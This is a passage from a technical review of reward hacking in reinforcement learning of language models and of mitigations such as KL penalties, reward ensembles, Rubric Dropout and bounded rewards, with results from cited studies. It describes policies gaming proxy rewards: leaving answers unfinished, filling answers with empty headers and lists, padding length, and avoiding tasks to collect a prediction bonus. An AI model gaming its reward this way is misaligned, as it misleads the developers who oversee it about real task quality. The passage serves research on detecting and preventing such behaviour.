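The Skywork experiments also tested a fixed KL penalty. The team trained the 7B model with β = 0.001 in the first stage, then raised the response limit to 16,000 tokens and ran the second stage both with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the KL divergence from the initial model quickly fell toward zero, and the AIME 2024 score improved little. The team therefore left the penalty out of all its released models.

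Such a light penalty had a surprisingly large effect. DeepSeek used the same coefficient, but with a moving reference. The Skywork result is good evidence that a fixed reference can limit improvement in the later stages of training, but it comes from benchmark scores alone. A penalty that pulls the policy almost all the way back to the initial model would also undo any hacks learned in the first stage, and we can't tell from an AIME score whether there were any.

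The report describes one problem that the team calls a form of reward hacking, which appeared while the entropy target was switched on. About 40% of responses initially ran past the first stage's 8,000-token limit and received no reward. To avoid penalising reasoning that might have succeeded with more room, the team tried leaving these responses out of the group calculation and giving them an advantage of zero. Accuracy among finished responses rose, but overall accuracy fell because the policy left more and more responses unfinished, which let it avoid the penalty for wrong answers on hard problems. At a limit of 32,000 tokens, AIME accuracy was no better than without the rule, so the team went back to counting unfinished responses as wrong. The entropy target did not prevent the problem and could not be expected to, since the fault was in how training scored unfinished responses.

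### Strong anchoring before online training

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that an anchor in one stage of training can cause reward hacking in the next by leaving the policy with too little entropy. They first trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, where a higher β holds the policy closer to its reference model. This stage was offline, meaning that the policy learned from a fixed set of responses, in this case the paired chat responses in UltraFeedback. They then trained each resulting policy online on GSM8K.

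The proxy reward was the average score from three reward models with 1.7 billion parameters each, and the gold score was the share of correct answers. To measure hacking, the team divided each score by its starting value, subtracted the gold score from the proxy score, and added up the positive gaps over the run. The last column shows the average disagreement between the three reward models.

| β in DPO | Total positive gap | Disagreement |
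|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The total for the highest β is 4.7 times the total for the lowest, and the highest-β run was also the first to cross the team's threshold for hacking. The team's explanation is that strong anchoring reduces the policy's entropy and makes its responses less varied, and that online training then quickly finds responses on which the reward models disagree and exploits their errors.

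Their measurements give little support to the first step. Entropy after DPO was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three policies. During online training, it rose slightly for the policy with the highest β and fell slightly for the one with the lowest. The paper states that entropy falls as β rises, but the proof in its appendix derives the opposite, which makes sense because a higher β reduces the reward's effect in the formula for the optimal policy.

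The runs differed in their online stage as well as their DPO training, because the online stage had its own KL penalty with a coefficient proportional to the same β. Before per-batch adjustment, this coefficient was nearly eight times as large in the most conservative run as in the least conservative. The larger gap could therefore come from the DPO training, the online stage or both.

The gap measure is fragile. At the lowest β, it swung as far as −3 million. The formula divides by the starting score plus a tiny constant, so if the first batch had no correct answers, an ordinary later gain would produce a number that large. A negative gap means that the gold score grew more than the proxy reward, although the paper interprets it as the proxy overestimating performance. Each β was run only once, with no error bars, and even if β had no effect, three totals would come out in increasing order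 one time in six.

Unlike most studies of clipping and entropy cited here, Sahoo and colleagues compared the proxy reward with an independent gold score. But their result is better treated as a hypothesis than as evidence that anchoring causes hacking. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025) suggests the opposite.

In that paper's summarisation and helpfulness experiments, DPO and REINFORCE (a simple policy-gradient algorithm) needed strong KL regularisation to avoid reward hacking, as judged by a Gemini model. The two findings could both be true, because Sahoo and colleagues varied the anchor in an earlier stage as well as in the run where hacking appeared.

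### Instability without a wrong reward

Training can also go wrong when the verifier is correct. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from what it calls objective-level hacking, in which the training procedure gives individual tokens the wrong weight, so the updates optimise something other than the intended objective.

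One source of wrong weights is the software. Developers often use one program to generate responses and another to train on them, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same model weights. If these differences are correlated with how much each token contributes to the objective, they add an unintended term:

effective objective ≈ intended objective + sum of covariances(token's contribution, generation probability / training probability)

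Training then follows the extra term as well as the reward. Clipping can add a similar term because it sets some tokens' weights to zero.

The team tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. They trained it on mathematics with four updates per batch and measured the mismatch between the two programs. A correction for the token weights slowed the growth of the mismatch without removing it, and improved validation accuracy.

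They then kept the lower clipping bound at 0.8 and compared upper bounds of 1.2, 1.24 and 1.28. The mismatch grew faster with tighter clipping. After 400 updates, the tightest setting was clipping 0.35% of tokens and the loosest 0.13%. The amount of clipping can't be the whole explanation, because a method that clips entire responses affected 8% to 15% of tokens without the same abnormal growth. Token-level clipping seems to have worsened a form of instability in this model, although it prevented a collapse in Chen and colleagues' Llama runs.

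Dong and colleagues measured instability and validation accuracy with rewards that were hard to exploit, so their results are weak evidence about reward hacking. But distinguishing instability from reward hacking helps with diagnosis. If the proxy reward and the gold score fall together while the mismatch between the two programs grows, the cause is more likely to be the training procedure than an exploited verifier. The two problems need separate fixes. Correcting the mismatch would leave a flawed verifier in place, and a more stable run could even give the policy longer to exploit it.

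### Honest solutions and undiscovered exploits

Higher entropy could keep honest solutions available after a policy has started to hack. GRPO can reinforce only the responses it samples. If each response has a 0.01 probability of being an honest solution, a group of 16 has about a 15% chance of containing at least one. If a more varied policy raises that probability to 0.05, the chance rises to 56%. This would matter most once developers repair the verifier and need the policy to find honest solutions again.

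The same arithmetic applies to a hack that the policy hasn't found yet. A more varied policy tries more odd formats and shortcuts, and GRPO can begin reinforcing one after a single success. In Huang and colleagues' theory, common responses can crowd out a rare one that earns a higher reward. Preventing this can preserve an exploit as well as an ingenious proof.

The effect probably also depends on timing. Chen and colleagues cite an approximation from Cui and colleagues (2025) in which entropy falls when likely responses earn the higher rewards and rises when unlikely ones do. A rare hack that starts to earn reward should therefore raise entropy at first. In a choice between two tokens, entropy is 0.06 nats when the hack token has a probability of 0.01, 0.69 at 0.5, and 0.06 again at 0.99. A rare honest method would produce the same curve, so a developer couldn't tell the two apart by watching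 entropy.

An entropy floor such as Skywork's has no effect while the hack is spreading and entropy is rising. It starts to limit the hack only once the hack dominates, and even then a floor of 0.2 nats on the choice of whether to hack would allow the hack about 95% of the time. Skywork's target covers the average entropy over all generated tokens, so a policy could meet it by varying its wording while using the hack in every response.

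A direct test would train against a verifier with a known flaw, repeat the run with several entropy targets and clipping bounds, and compare the proxy reward with a gold score at each checkpoint. It would also need to vary how often the initial model exploits the flaw. If the reasoning above is right, higher entropy should lead to hacking sooner when the initial model rarely exploits the flaw, and preserve more of the legitimate solutions when it often does.

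## Reward ensembles, uncertainty penalties and randomly dropped criteria

Unlike clipping and entropy control, a reward ensemble is meant to detect where the reward is wrong. Developers train several reward models, score each response with all of them, and treat disagreement as a sign that the score is unreliable. They can then constrain the policy only where its reward looks doubtful, which an ordinary KL penalty can't do.

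### Three ways to combine the scores

The simplest rule takes the mean of the scores, and the most cautious takes the minimum. A third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

combined reward = mean − λ × standard deviation

Here λ sets the cost of disagreement. The table applies the three rules, with λ = 0.5, to an honest answer and two hacks, each scored by three reward models:

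| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Hack that fools two models | 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Hack that fools all three | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

Averaging the scores ranks the hack that fools two models above the honest answer. The other two rules rank the honest answer above that hack, and the standard deviation rule does so for any λ above about 0.25. The hack that fools all three models ranks first under every rule and at every λ, because there is no disagreement to penalise.

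Some papers instead subtract the variance, the square of the standard deviation. With λ = 0.5, the hack that fools two models then beats the honest answer by 0.69 to 0.67. If the same models scored from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the honest answer would win by 6.6 to 2.6, because variance grows with the square of the scale. A λ that works for one set of reward models may therefore be far too weak or too strong for another.

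### Five reward models against a gold model

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment using ensembles of reward models. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of responses to about 46,000 instructions. In some experiments, the team flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They trained five proxy models on the same labels, changing only the random seed, which set the final scoring layer's starting values and the order of the data. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy for 3,000 PPO steps, using as its reward the mean of the five models' scores, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance.

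Without a KL penalty, the ensemble minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. When the team added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, the gold score stopped declining, with no notable loss in quality. With a single reward model, preventing the decline took a coefficient of 0.2, which left the gold score significantly lower. The ensemble therefore still needed a KL penalty in this experiment, but a coefficient one-twentieth as large was enough.

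The team also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. Even with 12,500 responses per prompt, neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation. This is a milder test than RL, because the initial model would still produce the chosen response once in several thousand tries.

With noisy labels, the variance between the five reward models grew about 2.5 times during PPO when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty. Training on the mean had pushed the policy toward responses that some models overrated, and the penalty lowered the reward for those responses.

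### Errors that every member shares

Random label flips are easy for an ensemble to handle because they give the reward models no consistent bias to learn. Human raters have consistent biases, such as favouring long or neatly formatted answers. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses real human preferences for two of its three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. The third task is to write summaries that stay factually consistent with a source document.

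They also varied the reward models more, pretraining five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuning each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. From these they built two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a finetune ensemble share one pretrained model, as in the study by Coste and colleagues, while the members of a pretrain ensemble each come from a different one.

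Eisenstein and colleagues had to make the ensemble members' scores comparable before combining them. A reward model trained on pairs learns only how much better one response is than another, and adding any constant to all its scores for a prompt leaves those differences unchanged. If one member's scores are all 2 points higher than the others', the minimum never comes from that member. They added a term to the training objective that keeps the sum of each pair's scores close to zero.

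On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. RL increased the disagreement, especially under a light KL penalty. The models therefore differed in ways that test accuracy didn't show but that mattered as soon as a policy began to optimise against one of them.

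Pretrain ensembles helped most. In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task, scored by a larger T5 reward model, the chosen summaries beat those of the initial policy 90% of the time with a pretrain ensemble, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 85.3% with a single reward model. The method of combining scores mattered less, though the mean was usually the best method or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

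During RL, the larger model's scores sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with pretrain ensembles, where it occurred only when the members were the smallest size. The larger model, a T5, had been trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained on that data, detected more reward hacking when used as a judge.

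Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for hacks that the ensemble had not prevented and found them on every task. About half of the assistant's answers became lists, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Training for factual consistency produced short, vague summaries with fewer numbers, since making fewer specific claims leaves less room for error. All five ensemble members gave these changes higher scores, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

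The team's explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but underestimate it far from that boundary, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Because RL moves the policy into that distant region, the ensemble's uncertainty estimates may be most misleadingly low late in a long run, when developers most need a warning. The runs by Sahoo and colleagues may show the same problem, since their measure of hacking more than tripled between the two higher values of β while disagreement between the reward models hardly changed.

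### Newer uncertainty penalties

An ensemble of five large reward models also needs about five times the memory and computation of one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as its reason for estimating uncertainty from a single trained reward model. This overhead matters more for reasoning models, because every member would have to process thousands of tokens per response.

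Two papers from 2026 examine how unreliable scores interact with GRPO. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* points out that GRPO treats every score in a group as equally reliable. Suppose three decent responses score 5, 6 and 7, and a hack that deserves 4 scores 18. The group mean becomes 9, and the best decent response gets an advantage of −0.38 instead of the +1.34 it would get if the hack had scored 4. The update then discourages all three decent responses and encourages the hack. The paper proposes giving uncertain scores less weight in the advantages.

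*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a different check, called SignCert-PO. It tests whether a small change to the reward model's weights could turn a response's advantage from positive to negative. If so, the training signal for that response is fragile. The check doesn't require training several reward models, but it could miss a bias that the reward model has learned firmly.

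There is also a theory that connects the older rules. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive this formula for combining scores:

combined reward = −β × ln(average of exp(−score / β))

A large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the result is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. At β = 1, the hack that two of the three models wrongly score highly gets 0.68 and the honest answer gets 0.67. At β = 0.5, the hack gets 0.63 and the honest answer gets 0.66. At β = 0.1, the full formula gives the hack 0.41, while the variance version gives it 0.26, which is lower than any of the three models' scores for it.

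For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set this β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty, though they note that the two can differ. If they are equal, weakening the KL penalty also means combining scores more cautiously. With NVIDIA's β of 0.0001, λ would be 5,000 in the variance version, and the full formula would return almost exactly the lowest score. Taking the lowest score was the rule that did worst for Eisenstein and colleagues. A variance estimated from only five models is also unreliable, with a typical error of about 71% of the true value. The hack that fools every model still gets 0.9 at any β. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments.

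### Applying the KL penalty selectively

Uncertainty can also determine how strongly the KL penalty applies. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) multiplies the penalty on each response by the variance of its reward. The more the reward models disagree about a response's score, the more strongly the penalty keeps that response close to its initial probability.

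This makes a shared error more dangerous. If every reward model gives the hack 0.9, the variance is zero and the KL penalty on that response disappears, whereas an ordinary KL penalty would still apply. The paper's proof that the method lowers the risk of ending up worse than the initial policy doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the reward model's errors are independent across responses and average zero, which rules out a common bias.

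For each combination of policy and reward model, the team trained 80 policies with the new method and 80 with ordinary PPO. The policies' final scores varied less with the new method. In one combination, ten reward models supplied the training reward for GPT-2 and a separate model supplied the gold score. In the others, a language-model judge gave each response a range of scores, and the team used the middle of that range as the true reward. A policy that fooled the judge would have raised the "true" reward too, so those experiments can't detect hacking of the judge. More consistent results across runs are useful, but every run could still find the same hack.

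A similar idea has stronger evidence in image generation. *GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) calculates the share of its batch that an image outscores under the training reward, then subtracts the share it outscores under two other reward models. A large difference suggests that the training reward is too high for that image. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images with the largest differences, and periodically resets the reference policy.

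In one experiment, the training reward checked whether images contained the requested objects in the right number and arrangement. The team also scored the images with HPSv3, a separate model of human preferences:

| Method | Training task | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO matched the unpenalised run on the training task and avoided most of that run's loss of image quality, though its quality still ended below the starting model's. Part of the benefit came from a bonus for varied images. Without that bonus, the HPSv3 score was 8.61. Two of the paper's other quality measures are less convincing as independent checks, because they are reward models that GARDO also uses to select which images to penalise.

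None of these experiments trained a language model to reason at length. Coste and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, Eisenstein and colleagues trained on summaries and chat replies, and GARDO was applied to image generation. Long reasoning is probably harder. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, so a reward model must score text unlike anything in its training data and extrapolate further as the policy changes. The members of an ensemble are most likely to share errors on such unfamiliar text.

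### Dropping criteria from a rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a single judge and varies which of its judgments count toward the reward. The judge, a language model, marks each criterion in a rubric as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. One rubric in the paper's data, for a question about a common elbow injury in children, has 16 criteria. Some require specific facts, such as the age at which the injury is most common, and others concern presentation.

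Many rubrics repeat generic criteria such as "well-organized". A policy that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can collect those points on every prompt, whatever the rest of the answer contains. Rubric Dropout makes this strategy less reliable by removing a random fraction f of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three, and calculating the reward from the rest. The judge already marks the whole rubric in one call, so dropping criteria requires no extra judging.

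All responses to a prompt must be scored on the same subset of criteria, which Yang and colleagues call a shared mask. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria. Response A meets the first four and response B meets the first three. If A were scored on the last three criteria and B on the first three, A would get 0.33 and B would get 1, although A is better. With a shared mask, A scores at least as well as B on every possible subset. The algorithm draws a new mask the next time the prompt appears in training.

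Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout shrinks every response's average advantage by the same factor, 1 − f, but it adds more noise to a lead that comes from one criterion than to an equal lead spread across several. Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points on a single heavily weighted criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With f = 0.5, both leads average 2 points, but the first is always either 4 or 0, while the second is usually between 1 and 3. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion more than it slows broad improvement, though they offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

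The same calculation suggests that the updates will still favour a hack on average, because it earns reward whenever its criterion remains. Randomly dropping criteria hardly affects a template that satisfies many of them at once. The paper likens random subsets to an ensemble, but the same judge marks all of them. If it accepts empty headings as evidence of thoroughness, it will do so in every subset.

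Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout further. The elbow rubric has three criteria that reward stating the age after which the injury becomes rare. If each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time, and otherwise the same content still earns points. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops each group together, so all three are dropped about half the time.

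### The medical and science runs

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science rubrics, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge that supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger gold judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's answers to separate test prompts. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, 1,000 prompts with physician-written rubrics, and the science test was 368 ResearchQA prompts not used in training. The gold judge graded only the tests because it cost at least 20 times as much per token.

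In the medical run of Qwen3-8B without dropout, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score on the same answers rose to 72%. The gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600.

A judge that is always too lenient would produce a gap, but would not make one score fall while the other rises. A gold judge biased against the policy's later style could, and the team acknowledges that the scores alone can't rule this out. But the answers point to hacking. Late in training they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but add little content.

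The table gives the average gold score over steps 400 to 600, after the decline had begun:

| Model and task | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 4B, medical | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 8B, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

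With 50% dropout, the 8B model gained about 2 points on the medical test and 7 on the science test. For the smaller models, the better dropout rate varies from row to row, and 50% dropout made no difference for the 1.7B model on the medical test.

Most of these results come from single runs. The team repeated only one, the 4B medical run with 50% dropout, and the late gold score was 23.1% instead of 26.2%, almost the same as without dropout. That 3-point difference between identical settings is larger than the 8B model's whole gain on the medical test. The 7-point science gain is harder to dismiss as noise, although nobody repeated that run.

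Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the 8B science run with 50% dropout, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak, about three quarters of the fall without dropout. Dropout barely changed the peaks, which were 31.5% against 31.2% on the medical test and 69.8% against 67.5% on the science test. The best checkpoints from the runs without dropout beat the late averages with dropout on both tests, so dropout mainly helps developers who can't tell when to stop training.

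To see whether dropout had only postponed the collapse, the team extended the 8B runs to two passes through the data, or roughly 900 steps. The runs with 50% dropout stayed ahead on both tasks. This result is encouraging, but the runs were still shorter than DeepSeek's or NVIDIA's, which lasted thousands of steps.

At step 600, the training judge accepted nearly the same share of criteria on the science test without dropout (89.5%) as with 50% dropout (88.3%). The gold judge confirmed 46.0% without dropout and 53.4% with it. The largest gains came on criteria that required analysis, such as comparing two approaches. Even with dropout, the training judge accepted, and the gold judge rejected, more than a third of all criteria.

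The best dropout rate is less certain than the method's overall effect. On the medical test, the 8B model's late gold scores were 28.7% at a rate of 20%, 29.2% at 30%, 28.5% at 40%, 30.1% at 50% and 27.7% at 60%. The dip at 40% has no obvious explanation besides chance. The drop at 60% may be real, since small subsets of criteria can leave out whole aspects of a good answer.

Block Dropout beat independent dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest difference, from the 4B medical runs, is the least reliable. Each method had two runs there, and the paper compares the later ones, in which Block Dropout scored 25.9% and independent dropout 23.1%. In the earlier runs, independent dropout led by 26.2% to 25.1%. Averaged over both pairs, Block Dropout leads by less than 1 point.

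Dropout also kept entropy higher late in training, at 0.35 on the science task compared with 0.30 without it. The more varied answers may have helped prevent hacking, or they may only reflect that the policy had not settled on a template. Yang and colleagues did not compare dropout with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, so their results don't show whether it can replace either. In the science run without dropout, every answer late in training reached the maximum length, so some of the fall in the gold score may come from answers being cut off.

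## Bounded rewards and length penalties

Ensembles and Rubric Dropout change which judgments go into a reward. Developers can also keep a single reward model and change how much a higher score increases the reward, or reduce the reward for long responses. Both changes are easy to add to an existing training recipe.

### A reward that levels off

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, introduced Preference as Reward (PAR), which turns a reward model's open-ended score into a number between 0 and 1:

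reward = average over references of σ(response score − reference score)

The references are the initial model's answers to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function. If three references score 1, 2 and 3, a response that scores 5 gets a reward of 0.94, the average of σ(4) = 0.98, σ(3) = 0.95 and σ(2) = 0.88. This reward is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the response to one of the references. Fu and colleagues used ten references per prompt by default, but one worked about as well.

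The sigmoid is steepest where the response and the reference score the same, which is where training starts. Above that, it flattens quickly:

| Score above reference | Reward | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0002 |

Fu and colleagues give two reasons for this shape. Very high scores are the least trustworthy, so the policy should gain little from increasing them further. Large rewards also disturb PPO's critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward, which gives the baseline for each advantage. They prove that PAR limits the variance of the quantity the critic predicts, but the limit is very loose. With their discount factor of 0.999, the limit is one million, while a single reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25.

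PAR also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Suppose a hack scores 8 points above the reference and an honest answer scores 4 points above it, and the initial model is 30 times as likely to write the honest answer. Fu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.005. With raw scores, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the hack over the honest answer by exp(4/0.005), or e^800, so the penalty has practically no effect. PAR shrinks the reward difference from 4 to about 0.018, which lowers the factor to about 34 and makes the two responses roughly equally likely. Raw scores would need a KL coefficient of about 1.1 to give the same odds, so some of PAR's protection may come from making a very small KL penalty effective.

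### Tests with PPO

For the main comparison, the team trained Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, with PPO on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The proxy reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. DeepSeek-V3, which supplied no training reward, judged how often the policy's answers beat the initial model's. After one epoch, the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, were as follows, with win rates adjusted for length:

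| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to within one SD of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log of the sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Averaged weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The clipped reward failed completely even though it has a ceiling, probably because the ceiling rises with the running mean. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, no response can earn more than 3, but once the policy has pushed the mean to 6, a response can earn 7. PAR's ceiling stays fixed because PAR compares every response with answers from the initial model.

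The team also tried a simpler option, capping the raw reward at a fixed value such as 5. This reduced hacking, and a lower cap reduced it further. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, lowering the proxy reward while improving the win rate. The table doesn't include a raw reward with a well-tuned KL penalty, which would be a much stronger baseline than a run that ended at 0.1%.

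It also compares checkpoints from the end of the epoch. By then, the policy trained on raw scores had collapsed into producing strings of half-relevant technical words, and stopping training earlier would have given a far better model. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little for the best checkpoint's win rate, but claim that it keeps the policy good for longer, so the choice of checkpoint matters less. By the standard set by the 2022 study, PAR therefore makes early stopping easier but does not perform much better than early stopping alone.

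When the team continued the three best methods for a second epoch, the win rate stayed fairly high and stable with PAR but declined with the averaged reward model and with the minimum–maximum rescaling. They suggest stopping when the PAR reward levels off, because in their runs the win rate was still high at that point. However, a plateau under PAR only means that the reward model scores nearly all of the policy's responses above the references, and the curve would look the same if the policy had reached that point by hacking.

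In the calibration test, the reward model's preference tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to about 0.8, but less closely above that. A preference of 0.8 corresponds to a score only 1.4 points above the reference, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope. PAR therefore keeps rewarding higher scores well into the less reliable range, though much less than the raw reward does.

A second set of experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness data, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. PPO with raw scores led to reward hacking on three of four base models. On Gemma2-9B, the win rate fell to zero with raw scores, while the PAR run stayed stable. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B-Base, didn't collapse with either reward. Two of the paper's authors compared 200 pairs of responses from the PAR runs by hand. They preferred the policy's response in 70% and 71.5% of cases, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%, so the judge's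 average wasn't an obvious artefact.

### How GRPO enlarges the differences again

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo the sigmoid's flattening. With two responses per group, it does so entirely:

| Response | Score above reference | PAR reward | Advantage from raw score | Advantage from PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 4 | 0.9820 | −1 | −1 |
| Hack | 8 | 0.9997 | +1 | +1 |

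The mean lies halfway between the two rewards and the standard deviation is half the gap, so each reward is one standard deviation from the mean, however small the gap. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also points out that normalization preserves only the sign of the difference.

In larger groups, the sigmoid can still reduce a hack's advantage. For example, a group might contain four honest answers that score 0, 1, 1 and 2 points above the reference and a hack that scores 8 points above it. With raw scores, the hack gets an advantage of +1.95 and all four honest answers get negative advantages, so training makes even the best of them less likely. With PAR, the hack gets +1.38 and the best honest answer gets +0.67. PAR therefore helps when a hack is a rare outlier among honest answers.

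PAR helps less once every response in the group is on the flat part of the curve. If five responses score 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, their highest and lowest PAR rewards differ by less than 0.018. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which multiplies the differences by about 150, so the top response still gets an advantage of +0.82, compared with +1.41 from raw scores. This division also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. PPO normalises advantages too, but Fu and colleagues' implementation does this across a whole batch, after subtracting the KL penalty from the reward, so the reward and penalty keep their relative weight.

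GRPO also already limits the effect of extreme rewards. If it uses the sample standard deviation, no advantage in a group of n responses can exceed (n − 1)/√n. For 16 responses, that limit is 3.75, however high one of them scores. The bound that PAR adds is therefore partly redundant with GRPO.

The GRPO results fit this. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw scores while the proxy reward kept rising. With PAR, the win rate also fell as the proxy reward rose, but only to about 0.62. On both Gemma2 models, GRPO showed only mild signs of late hacking with either reward. On Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores did slightly better than PAR, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues think PAR matters less here because GRPO has no critic to destabilise. The normalisation could also explain this, and their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

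The division can cause much worse problems when developers add a small bonus to the main reward. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen3 models on household tasks of up to 50 steps in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Success earned 10 points. At each step, the policy also predicted what it would observe next, and a rule added a little reward if its predictions had become more accurate or subtracted a little if they had become less accurate. These changes cancelled over an episode, so their total could never exceed 0.1 points.

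The bonus was small compared with the 10 points for success, but early in training the policy often failed every attempt in a group, and then the bonus supplied most of the difference between responses. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which scaled this small difference up to a full-sized advantage. By the end of training, the policy had learned to stay where nothing surprising happened, so it predicted its observations almost perfectly but almost never completed a task. Cutting the bonus coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 made no difference, because the division cancels the coefficient. When Wang removed only the division, the success rate returned to the level of runs without the bonus.

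This is the best evidence that bounding the reward doesn't also bound the update. It is a single-author preprint, but its predictions were preregistered, and task success is a much more reliable gold score than a judge's opinion. The collapse also happened at three model sizes.

The obvious remedy seems to be to leave out the division and only subtract the group mean, as Dr. GRPO does (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved both quality and variety with a learned reward model, whose small score differences are mostly noise, but made little difference with sparse, accurate rewards. Fu and colleagues didn't test PAR without the division, so PAR's value for GRPO-style training remains uncertain.

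Another option is to restrict when a bonus applies. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) caps its bonus for varied reasoning and gives it only to correct answers. Requiring correctness probably matters more than the cap, because when every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO has no bonus to enlarge. In a group where every answer is correct, though, the bonus would still be the only difference in reward.

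### Wrong answers that earn full marks

Rewards from a 0-or-1 verifier and rubric scores are already bounded, yet policies hacked both in the *Verifier Errors in RLVR* and Rubric Dropout experiments. If a wrong answer scores 1, no transformation of the reward can distinguish it from a right answer, which also scores 1.

A sigmoid can't reverse a ranking either. If a hack scores 5 points above the reference and an honest answer scores 2 points above it, PAR gives them rewards of 0.99 and 0.88, so training will still favour the hack if the KL penalty is light. But a bound can limit a hack whose score keeps growing as the policy exaggerates it, such as an answer that gains a little with every extra technical term. Once the score is a few points above the reference, further exaggeration adds almost no reward.

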